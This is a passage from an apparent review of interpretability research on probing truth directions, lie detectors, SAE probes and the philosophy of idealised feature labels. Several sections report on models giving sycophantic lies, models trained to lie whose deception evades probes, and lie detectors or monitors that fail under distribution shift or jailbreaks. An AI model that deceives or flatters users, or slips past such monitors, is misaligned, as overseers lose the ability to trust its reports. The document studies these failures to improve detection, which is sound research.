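Even a well-tested role belongs to a particular model. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 has no natural counterpart with the same number in another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore asks in what respects components of different models could be "the same", and proposes five *axes of correspondence*:

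- **Functional:** they do the same thing.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are at a similar depth in the network.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in a similar way.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum requirement. The other axes can make a claim of sameness more convincing, or show where two models differ.

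To test the developmental and positional axes, Trott studied *1-back heads*, which attend from each token to the one just before it. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention that a head gives from token *i* to token *j*, its score on a sentence of *n* tokens is

$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A(i,\,i-1).$$

A score of 1 means the head always attends fully to the previous token. Trott measured this score at 16 points in the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each of the four model sizes had nine versions, trained from different random starting weights.

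Strong 1-back attention usually emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in their highest scores over training. In larger models, 1-back attention appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions were less consistent; in the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

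Trott deliberately chose an easy case for generalisation, since these models have closely related designs and the same training data. The experiment also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. It therefore provides no direct evidence on the functional axis, which covers claims such as "this head moves names".

There is some functional evidence for the two-name task. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that found consistent circuits for it across Pythia models of different sizes. But Franco and colleagues found that the circuits for individual prompts vary mainly with the order of the names in GPT-2, and with smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. A researcher who had tested both name orders in GPT-2 would therefore still need to find out which differences between prompts matter in Pythia.

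## Testing concept directions under changed conditions

Researchers usually fit a direction for a concept such as truth on a few kinds of labelled sentence. To find out whether the direction still tracks the concept on other inputs, they apply it, unchanged, to inputs with a different topic, wording, language or speaker, which they call a *transfer* test.

### Fitting a direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models of three sizes, using simple statements whose truth is not in dispute. Each of their own datasets kept to one topic and one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so the statements in it differed in little except their truth. Patching showed that activations at the end of a statement affect whether the model goes on to call it true. The researchers therefore took the activations there and calculated the direction

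$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

where *μ*⁺ and *μ*⁻ are the average activations for true and false statements. A new statement's score is *θ·h*, where *h* is its activation minus the average for its dataset.

Logistic regression, the more common method, finds the weights that best separate the training examples. If another feature varies in the data and its direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, the fitted direction tilts away from truth to cancel out that feature. The tilted direction may classify well but poorly reflect how the model represents truth.

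In the two larger models, directions fitted on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish words. The directions therefore can't have been specific to numbers.

The truth directions might still have tracked how probable the text was. On the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the largest model gave to the text. Marks and Tegmark therefore fitted another direction on 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This direction did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance where probable statements tend to be false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. The truth directions therefore track something beyond probability. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that this could still be whether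 a statement is commonly believed, because every statement in their own datasets was uncontroversial.

### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier truth probe on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe was a small neural network rather than a single direction, but the same question arises about where it holds. They trained it on affirmative statements about several topics, and it correctly classified 81–83% of scientific facts, a topic absent from its training data. When they added "not" to these facts, accuracy fell to 37–41%. Training on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

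A probe that had picked up nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 37% means this one was ranking many of the statements consistently but in the wrong order. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general contexts.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a different explanation. They approximate the activation of a statement as

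$$h \approx \mu_{\text{topic}} + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction *t_G* points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction *t_P* does so only in affirmative statements, and in negated ones it points the other way.

A probe fitted only on affirmative statements can't separate the two, so it finds roughly *t_G* + *t_P*. In negated statements, truth lies along *t_G* − *t_P*. If we multiply these together, we get

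$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if *t_G* is longer than *t_P*, performs at chance if the two are equally long, and labels true statements false and false statements true if *t_P* is longer.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions in Llama 3 8B. Across affirmative and negated statements, *t_G* had an AUROC of 0.98, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). A classifier built on *t_G* correctly labeled about 94% of statements on topics absent from its training data, and its accuracy was only slightly lower on German translations than on English.

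It also scored 94% on role-play replies, such as those of an estate agent hiding a termite problem, while logistic regression scored 79%. But the test used only half of the 208 replies, the 49 that the first author classified by hand as clear lies and the 55 classified as clearly truthful.

All of these results come from layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, *t_P* explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and *t_G* about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers *t_G* explained the larger share. Given these shares, the formula predicts that a probe fitted on affirmative statements will rank negated statements in reverse in early layers and recover later. As predicted, the probe's AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers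 4 to 10, and the probe transferred well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

The choice of layer can't be the full explanation, though. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, where this account predicts success. They also used an older model, a more flexible probe and the last word instead of the full stop, and no experiment here shows which of these differences matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Its test is lenient, since it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

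### What a failed transfer can mean

Before interpreting a failure, a researcher should fit a fresh probe in the new context and test it on held-out examples from that context. If the fresh probe also fails, the model may not represent the concept there, or may represent it in a way that a linear probe can't find. If the fresh probe succeeds, the original failure has three main explanations, which predict different results in further tests.

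| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The name is wrong, and the direction tracks something that went with the concept in the training data | Use inputs on which the concept and the suspected rival disagree | The scores follow the rival |
| The concept has more than one dimension | Fit on the old and new contexts together, then test on a third | A few shared directions work in the third context |
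| The model represents the concept differently in the new context | The same test on a third context | The joint directions fail there, although a fresh probe works in each context |

Testing the joint probe in a third context is essential because the probe can be perfect in two contexts that share no truth direction. Suppose a model represents truth along *d*₁ in ordinary statements and along a perpendicular direction *d*₂ in role-play, and never uses both at once. If both have length 1, the joint direction *d*₁ + *d*₂ scores every true statement +1 and every false one −1 in both contexts. In a third context, where truth lies along a direction *d*₃ perpendicular to both, the joint probe would do no better than chance.

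Tests with negated statements support representing truth in several dimensions. Bürger and colleagues fitted a general truth direction, *t_G*, on affirmative and negated statements, and it transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data.

The explanations can also overlap. The product *τp* is +1 for true affirmative statements and for false negated ones, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". So *t_P* might represent whether the things in the sentence belong together, which Marks and Tegmark call "close association". A probe that mixes *t_G* with *t_P* has the wrong name, and describing what it missed also takes two dimensions.

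### Results on newer models

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) fitted separate probes for different question-answering tasks in three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but often failed on other tasks. Probes for different kinds of tasks had nearly perpendicular directions. The paper takes this as evidence against a universal geometry of truth.

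Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think this inference is premature. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes fitted on any one type worked well on the others.

The same probes failed on *sycophantic lies*. To collect these, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The original probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, although a probe fitted on them detected them almost perfectly. The model therefore contained the information needed to detect these lies, but the probes originally labelled "truth" did not capture it.

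A probe fitted on all the domains together did well on all of them, but as the example with *d*₁ and *d*₂ shows, this doesn't establish a shared direction. Ying and colleagues also removed directions from the activations and fitted new probes. They found five perpendicular directions that each worked across all the domains. After they removed these and others shared by some of the domains, each remaining direction worked in one domain and performed close to chance in the others. They conclude that general, narrow and intermediate truth directions coexist.

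This is good evidence for a mixture, but the researchers evaluated the general directions on the same domains the directions came from. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

They also tested whether "truth" was the wrong name. They asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. A probe fitted on this data scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. This is well below chance, which suggests that the probe partly tracked literal truth, but with true and false swapped because of its training labels.

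The models seem to represent sycophantic lies differently from other types of lies, possibly because of training. Before chat training, probes fitted on four of the types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both Llama 70B and 8B. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. The range of statements on which a truth direction works can therefore differ between two versions of one model.

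Ying and colleagues explain the nearly perpendicular directions in earlier work by how the angle was calculated. Activations in their data vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and an ordinary angle gives the other dimensions equal weight. They propose

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma b}},$$

where *a* and *b* are the two probes' directions and *Σ* is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. But the formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect there, another that gives similar scores must also do well. The measure also requires a probe fitted in the new domain, so it can't warn anyone who has no labels from that domain.

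Poulis and colleagues tested probes on harder statements and different prompts. A probe fitted on two-city statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe fitted on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model can process a two-city statement as two separate facts, so a direction that works on those statements may not capture counting. The researchers could not rule out an effect of sentence length, since longer lists also make longer sentences.

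When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the fitted direction became almost perpendicular to the one fitted without the question. This comparison calls for some caution because it used the ordinary angle, but transfer between the two prompts also dropped sharply in some layers. The question also helped probes fitted on sums with two operations transfer to simple facts. These probes transferred only weakly without it and scored 0.96 on average with it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) put a premise before the statement instead, which according to Poulis and colleagues can also change a probe's output.

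*Did You Lie?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the broadest of these tests. It tried four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers also trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed something other than what they said. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. The researchers conclude that existing detectors can't support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying.

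Lie detectors may fail partly because they are trained on the wrong examples. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the hypothesis that detectors learn the wrong features when they are trained on lies the model did not produce itself. This could explain the failure on trained-in lies only if those detectors were trained on such examples. It also doesn't fully explain the sycophancy results, because Ying and colleagues used the model's own answers, and probes fitted on sycophantic lies still didn't transfer to ordinary truth.

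### Probes built from SAE latents

A probe that can use only a few SAE latents is less able to fit accidental differences in its training data, so researchers hoped it would transfer better. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B, where the task was to recognise prompts that ask for something harmful, whether or not the model refuses.

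The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get past a model's refusals. They also made some requests harmless without changing the alarming text, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 test examples from outside the training distribution came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that were not in the training data.

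| Probe | Training distribution | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit the training data | Much worse than the ordinary probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Fitted well and worked on held-out examples | Distinctly worse than the ordinary probe |

Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did significantly worse under the shift. The SAE therefore seems to discard information about harmful intent, and the restriction to a few latents isn't the only problem.

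Smith and colleagues leave open whether the SAE missed a concept that the model has. The model may instead have no single concept of harmful intent, and the ordinary probe may succeed by combining many related concepts. In that case, the phrase "the harmful-intent direction" would be misleading about the model, though it would still be a useful name for a detector.

The SAE's latents did help the researchers discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in format, for example in whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison. This may have helped the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have learned to rely on the formatting.

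Other results are also unfavourable, but more mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAE probes sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. The same researchers' summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that SAE probes do not consistently beat standard methods in difficult conditions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes that detect answerable questions in one dataset also work on four others. Ordinary probes did better than SAE latents within a dataset, but both transferred unevenly.

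*Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that recent evaluations may understate the value of SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift. This objection is reasonable for tests on clean datasets, but it applies less to the harmful-intent experiment, which changed both the datasets and the jailbreaks.

### Directions that read well and steer badly

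A direction that classifies well in a new context may still fail to change the model's behaviour there. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues (2024) as an example of a highly accurate probe whose direction did not steer the model reliably.

Marks and Tegmark measured both abilities. They fitted directions on bare statements, then added them to the activations of Spanish–English statements in a prompt that asked the model to answer TRUE or FALSE. If *D* is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect on false statements is

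$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. They made the corresponding calculation for true statements, subtracting the direction. These are the results for directions calculated as a difference of averages:

| Statements used to fit the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
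|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on the Spanish data but cut its steering effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. The direction for likely text was a poor truth probe across the datasets, yet steering with it changed many answers, so an effect on behaviour doesn't show what a direction represents. The steering effect also depends on how the direction is fitted. In the 13B model, the direction that logistic regression found from the city statements had an effect of only 0.13 on false statements, compared with 0.77 for the difference of averages.

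Ying and colleagues found that the effect of steering could reverse depending on the direction used. They steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions for single domains raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which is about a 5% rise in the odds if the logarithms are natural. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the direction for sycophantic lies lowered it further.

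The effect also depended on the question, and was minimal where the model had originally favoured the wrong answer. On the 10% of questions where the model was most confident of the right answer, single-domain directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. Steering mostly reinforced correct answers instead of fixing wrong ones. An average can also hide a reversal, as it did when researchers steered answers to the gun-rights questions.

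The example with *d*₁ and *d*₂ shows how a direction can work better for reading a concept than for steering. A researcher can read truth perfectly from the joint direction in both contexts, because the irrelevant half adds nothing to the score. Steering along the joint direction, however, also adds the irrelevant half to the model. At a fixed total strength, the component along the direction that the current context uses is only 1/√2, or 71%, of the total. With ten separate contexts, it would be 32%.

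The rest of the push may do nothing, or it may activate something that affects the output in another way. If part of it works against the intended answer, the effect can reverse. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their general direction, which mixed variation related to facts with variation related to sycophancy. They have not shown that this mixing is the cause, but it is consistent with the harm from the sycophancy direction. Based on their results, a monitor could use the general direction in all the domains it was fitted on, but someone trying to improve factual answers would do better with a direction fitted on facts.

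## What a simplified description leaves out or gets wrong

Many feature labels are false if read strictly. The Arabic-script latent is sometimes active on other text, and directions labelled "truth" fail on some kinds of lies. But scientists in other fields often rely on descriptions they know to be false. Physicists, for example, calculate the pressure of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. Philosophers of science have debated when such descriptions explain and when they mislead, and their arguments also apply to descriptions of neural networks.

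### Omission and distortion

*Abstraction* leaves detail out of a description without making it false. *Idealisation* makes the description false in some respect, usually because the false version is simpler. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the London Underground map as an example of idealisation. The map leaves out detail, but it also draws winding tunnels as neat lines.

"The latent responds to Arabic script" is an abstraction because it is true but omits how strongly the latent responds, in which contexts, and to what else. "The latent responds only to Arabic script" is an idealisation because it is false. The researchers found that 19% of the tokens that activated the latent were not Arabic script. The idealisation is still useful to someone who looks only at activations above 5, where about one token in 50 is not Arabic script.

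An abstraction leaves facts out but stays true when they are added, whereas an idealisation contradicts them. For example, "the latent responds only to Arabic script" is an idealisation if 19% of the latent's activations are on other text. Charts usually label such a latent just "Arabic script", which a reader can take as either an abstraction or an idealisation. Even if the reader takes it as an abstraction, which is the true reading, the label can mislead because it omits activation strength, and the reader may assume that strength doesn't matter.

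Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealisation as the *intentional* introduction of distortion. By this definition, a false description that a language model wrote and nobody checked is a mistake. It becomes an idealisation only if a researcher finds out what it gets wrong and keeps it anyway. Potochnik's looser definition in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), as quoted in Mapping Ignorance's *Misunderstanding idealization, truth, and understanding (1)* (2024), covers assumptions made "without regard for whether they are true". Many automatic labels would qualify under that definition, so calling them idealisations would do little to defend them.

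### Reasons to keep a false description

Galileo wanted to study how objects fall without air resistance. He had no vacuum, so he used the setting with the least resistance he could find and treated it as if it had none. Weisberg calls this *Galilean* idealisation, a distortion that makes a problem manageable and that researchers should remove once they can. Labelling a latent from 20 passages because a larger test costs too much is similar, and it becomes harder to justify as automated tests get cheaper.

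*Minimalist* idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon, and it can remain useful after a fuller account is available. For example, describing GPT-2's head 10.7 as performing copy suppression leaves about 23% of the head's direct effect unexplained, but someone who wants to know why the head lowers the score of a repeated word may not need the rest.

In *multiple-models* idealisation, researchers use several incompatible models because no single one meets all their goals. The US National Weather Service, for instance, combines three inconsistent models because this gives the most accurate forecasts. A researcher could likewise use a small SAE to study broad topics and a large one to study particular words, although the two divide the same activations differently.

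Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, add a fourth kind, for models that aren't meant to represent any real system. In their example, animals compete for a resource that raises fitness by *V*. "Hawks" fight until they win or suffer an injury that lowers fitness by *C*, and "doves" retreat from a fight. If *C* is greater than *V*, the population is stable when a fraction *V*/*C* are hawks. The model shows that selection acting on individuals could produce restraint, but it assumes an infinite, asexual population, so it can't show how restraint evolved in any actual species. Toy networks can be used the same way. The three-unit copying network proves that a swap can succeed through a route the network doesn't normally use, but it provides no evidence of how often this happens in GPT-2.

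Philosophers disagree about which factors a description may distort. Michael Strevens, who holds a minimalist view, allows it to distort only factors that make no difference to the result. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik also allows it to distort factors that do make a difference, provided they don't matter to the researchers' immediate interests. Suppose a latent's weak activations have a small but real effect on the output. Strevens's view would count against a label that ignores them. Potochnik's view would allow the label for a study of how the model processes long Arabic passages, but not for a monitor that has to catch single Arabic words.

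A description can succeed at one aim and fail at another. A review of Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of climate models with differing assumptions, which may be useful for prediction but not for understanding how the climate changes. The ordinary probe for harmful intent could be another example, since it is a good detector but may not match any single concept in the model.

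Some philosophers object that only the true parts of an idealised account give understanding, while the false parts just make it convenient. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik replies that the burden of proof should fall on those who insist on truth. This dispute matters little to someone using a feature label, who in either case has to know which conclusions the false parts could make unreliable.

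### The range over which a generalisation holds

The philosopher James Woodward argues that a causal generalisation can explain even if it holds only over a limited range of interventions. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it stretches, but this rule fails if the spring stretches so far that it deforms. Within its range, the rule gives the force that a different stretch would have produced. A barometer reading predicts storms, but this relationship has no such range, because moving the needle by hand never changes the weather.

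The ideal gas law has a similar limit. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it includes the attraction between molecules (*a*) and the space they take up (*b*):

$$P_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{nRT}{V}, \qquad P_{\text{vdW}} = \frac{nRT}{V-nb}-\frac{an^2}{V^2}.$$

The ideal gas law is *PV = nRT*, where *P* is pressure, *V* volume, *n* the amount of gas, *R* a constant and *T* temperature. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, it gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation does in 25 litres, and about 25% higher in half a litre. A physicist can therefore use the van der Waals equation to calculate in advance where the simpler law will fail. Nobody has a comparable theory for a latent, so researchers have to find the limits of its label by testing it.

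Suppose that adding up to 10 units of a latent's direction makes a model steadily more likely to answer in Arabic, while adding 50 makes it repeat a single word. The claim "adding up to 10 units makes Arabic answers more likely" can explain why the model switched language at 6 units, and it implies that the switch would have been less likely at 3. The result at 50 is consistent with this claim, but would make it false if the range were left out. The range is therefore part of the claim, and including it does not mean the claim has failed.

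The same reasoning applies to claims about what activates a latent. For these claims, the intervention is an edit to the text, such as replacing an English word with its Arabic translation. Such a claim might hold for single words and whole sentences but not for Arabic written in Latin letters.

A range must also extend beyond the cases already tested. If the researcher tried 2, 4 and 6 units and claims nothing about 5, the claim only records the results. The evidence limits how far the range may extend. For example, Joshi and colleagues say that changing a model's refusals under tested conditions doesn't justify a claim about new jailbreaks.

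### Sentences that tolerate exceptions

Most labels don't state the range in which they hold. "This neuron detects curves" resembles what linguists call a *generic sentence*, such as "tigers have stripes" or "mosquitoes carry malaria". People accept the first even though an occasional tiger has no stripes, and the second even though most mosquitoes don't carry the parasite. Neither sentence gives a proportion, and the two proportions are very different.

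Saying that a neuron detects curves omits its recall (the share of curves it is active on) and its precision (the share of its activations that are on curves). Suppose neuron A has 90% recall and 30% precision, and neuron B has 30% recall and 90% precision. A researcher could describe either as detecting curves. But when neuron A is active, the image probably has no curve at that point, and when neuron B is inactive, it may well have missed a curve.

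People probably accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", even though most mosquitoes don't, because the disease is so serious. Researchers could be similarly lenient with labels that concern safety. If a latent is active on many chemistry texts, a few of them about bombs, a researcher may remember the bombs and label it "bomb-making".

A generic sentence such as "this neuron detects curves" can be true despite exceptions, and it is unclear how many exceptions would make it false. The wording therefore allows a researcher who has seen only the examples that activate the neuron most strongly to say it sincerely, and a reader to take it to mean that the neuron detects curves almost every time.

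### When an idealised account explains

The debate about idealisation in machine learning has mostly concerned methods such as LIME, which explains a single decision of a complex model. If a model rejects a loan application, LIME makes many small changes to the application, records the model's output for each version, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs. The weights indicate which facts mattered most for applications similar to the original.

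Critics object that this is rationalisation. LIME's formula works nothing like the original model and sometimes gives different answers, so they doubt that it helps people understand the model much. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. The ideal gas law also misrepresents how gases work and makes imperfect predictions, yet people learn something about gases from it.

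Fleisher looks for three benefits to distinguish an idealisation from a mere falsehood. An idealisation makes a model simple enough to understand. It *flags* a factor that makes no difference by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero interaction between molecules. It also suppresses some real causes so that a pattern of interest stands out. He treats these benefits as evidence rather than proof, since anyone can invent a simple, false model. The model must also make useful predictions.

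Feature labels are simple and focused, but they usually don't indicate that they are simplifications. Anyone competent to use the ideal gas law knows that it ignores interactions between molecules. But someone who reads "Arabic-script feature" can't tell from the label that the latent is also active on other text.

Sullivan thinks that LIME and similar methods often fail as idealisations. She compares them to a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, its modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This changed the answer to the question people were asking by placing too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. The ideal gas law also makes a false assumption, but it hardly affects the answer at low pressure.

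Her framework starts with the purpose of an explanation, then asks what kind of idealisation suits that purpose, which rules can test it, and what its audience will understand. She considers three possible rules. Let *b* be the original model and *e* the explanation. The *mapping* rule requires them to agree on every input:

$$b(x)=e(x)\quad\text{for all }x.$$

The *elimination* rule concerns *Iₑ*, the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any set *Y* of them from the full set of features *X* must leave the decision unchanged:

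$$b(X\setminus Y)=b(X)\quad\text{for all }Y\subset I_e.$$

The *probabilistic* rule relaxes either of these by requiring it to hold with a probability above some threshold.

In the work Sullivan cites, the best method of this kind agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She thinks even an 80% threshold may be too low if the explanation is meant to identify causes. A looser standard may be enough for finding faults in a model, but a person refused a loan may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

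A feature label can pass the mapping rule but fail the elimination rule. In the earlier example of an SAE trained on text where Arabic script appears only in poems, the label "Arabic script" correctly predicts every activation in that text, so it passes the mapping rule there. But the label implies that poetry is irrelevant, and the latent is only half as active on an Arabic news report. The label would therefore fail a version of the elimination rule that compares activation strengths.

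Fleisher and Sullivan disagree less than this contrast may suggest. Fleisher argues that such methods can in principle give understanding, but he grants that they may rarely do so at present. Sullivan asks whether particular methods do. Her question is more useful for a feature label, because nobody doubts that a simplified label can be informative.

She also points out that the gas law works partly because its audience knows where the distortions are. An SAE label can be inaccurate in two ways, because the SAE reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly and the label then describes the latent imperfectly. A user who knows only the label's error rate would miss the SAE's own errors.

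### Exact descriptions that nobody can use

A latent's encoder formula always describes exactly when the latent is active. For the Arabic latent in the one-layer transformer, the formula consists of 512 weights, one for each neuron, and a constant. But a person could not use it to guess whether the latent will respond to a shopping list in Persian.

An exact description in words can be as unhelpful as a simplified one. The latent for "starts with S" was inactive on "short", so an accurate label would have to list "short" and every other exception. That list might be very long and would apply only to that SAE. Rohwer and Rice mention a similar trade-off in biology, where making a model more precise makes it less general. Combined causal models involve a related choice between strength and accuracy.

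Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose judging explanations in mechanistic interpretability by virtues drawn from four approaches in the philosophy of science: Bayesian reasoning, Thomas Kuhn's work, David Deutsch's work, and the view that explanations should appeal to laws. They also call for a clearer definition of simplicity. Researchers can measure how much accuracy a shorter label loses, but they need such a definition to measure how much simpler the label is.

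Deutsch's main criterion for a good explanation is that it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. Labels based on a few top examples are often easy to vary. If a neuron's top images all show curved edges, "curves", "rounded objects" and "curved edges against a plain background" may fit them equally well. Adding detail makes the label harder to vary only if the researcher has tested that detail.

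### Stable accounts with changing parts

Sometimes a description is unreliable because it refers to the wrong level of the system. Hu and colleagues suggest that a higher-level account may remain stable while the parts that carry it out vary. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, although its components changed. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features were unstable across independently trained SAEs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

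If this is right, some apparent exceptions to a label are exceptions only at a lower level of description. For example, "head 9.9 moves names" may be false in a second model where "some late heads move names" is true. Hu and colleagues recommend testing how well a claim holds under different conditions, then revising the level of description if necessary.

But a claim can also seem stable because it has become too general to fail. An example is the trivial model in the arithmetic task, which contained only the final sum. A higher-level account therefore needs to predict something about how the network works internally, such as which intermediate quantity will change after an intervention.

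The overlap between two subspaces also needs a comparison with chance. If two SAEs yielded random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space, a direction from one would have, on average, *k*/*d* of its squared length inside the other. In a 768-dimensional space, that is 1.3% for 10-dimensional subspaces and 52% for 400-dimensional ones. An overlap of 60% would therefore be strong evidence of stability in the first case and much weaker evidence in the second.

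Researchers should also decide how the parts correspond to the higher-level account before they examine the new model. If they can choose the correspondence afterwards, they may find the expected algorithm in almost any network, as the results on non-linear transformations showed. The higher-level account can also be less stable than the description of the parts. In the two-name task, for example, the heads' roles carried over to new prompts better than the proposed algorithm did.

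### Whether "idealisation" can excuse any error

If researchers may call any error an idealisation, no result can count against their labels. A label that is wrong for 40% of activations would be an idealisation just as much as one that is wrong for 2%. This is a serious objection to Potochnik's looser definition in particular, because that definition doesn't require anyone to know what the error is.

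Researchers who treat a description's errors as an idealisation should state how much error they will tolerate before they run the test. Suppose a researcher predicts that at least 90% of a latent's activations above 5 will be on Arabic script, then checks 200 new ones. If the true figure were 80%, the chance of finding 180 or more on Arabic script would be less than one in a thousand. The claim could easily have failed, so passing is evidence for it. If the researcher had called the errors an idealisation only after seeing the result, the claim would have passed whatever the result was.

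A tolerance stated in advance can still be too generous. In the logic task, a swap that did nothing would nearly have met the 80% threshold. The tolerance should also depend on what the label is for. An error rate that is harmless in a first exploration of a model could be unacceptable in a monitor.

A total error rate can also hide where the errors fall, which was the problem with the Dutch model. A monitor may still work well if it misses 2% of deceptive messages at random, but not if that 2% includes every phishing email. Researchers therefore need to specify which kinds of error they will tolerate as well as how many.

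Narrowing the range of a claim can protect it from counterexamples. A researcher might claim that a latent responds only to Arabic script, find many exceptions among weak activations, and then limit the claim to activations above 5. This is a reasonable revision, but the researcher can't confirm the limit with the same data used to choose it, and needs to make a new prediction and test it on new data.

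Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the standard account, in which researchers can justify an idealisation only by removing it completely and comparing the result with the truth, is itself too idealised. Using examples from physics, they relax the requirement for how close the comparison must come to a realistic theory and identify at least three kinds of procedure. For a feature label, a partial check could restore one omitted factor at a time. A researcher who has ignored weak activations could include them and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the label left out something that matters for that purpose, even if nobody yet has an exact description to replace it.

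## Matching the wording of a claim to its evidence

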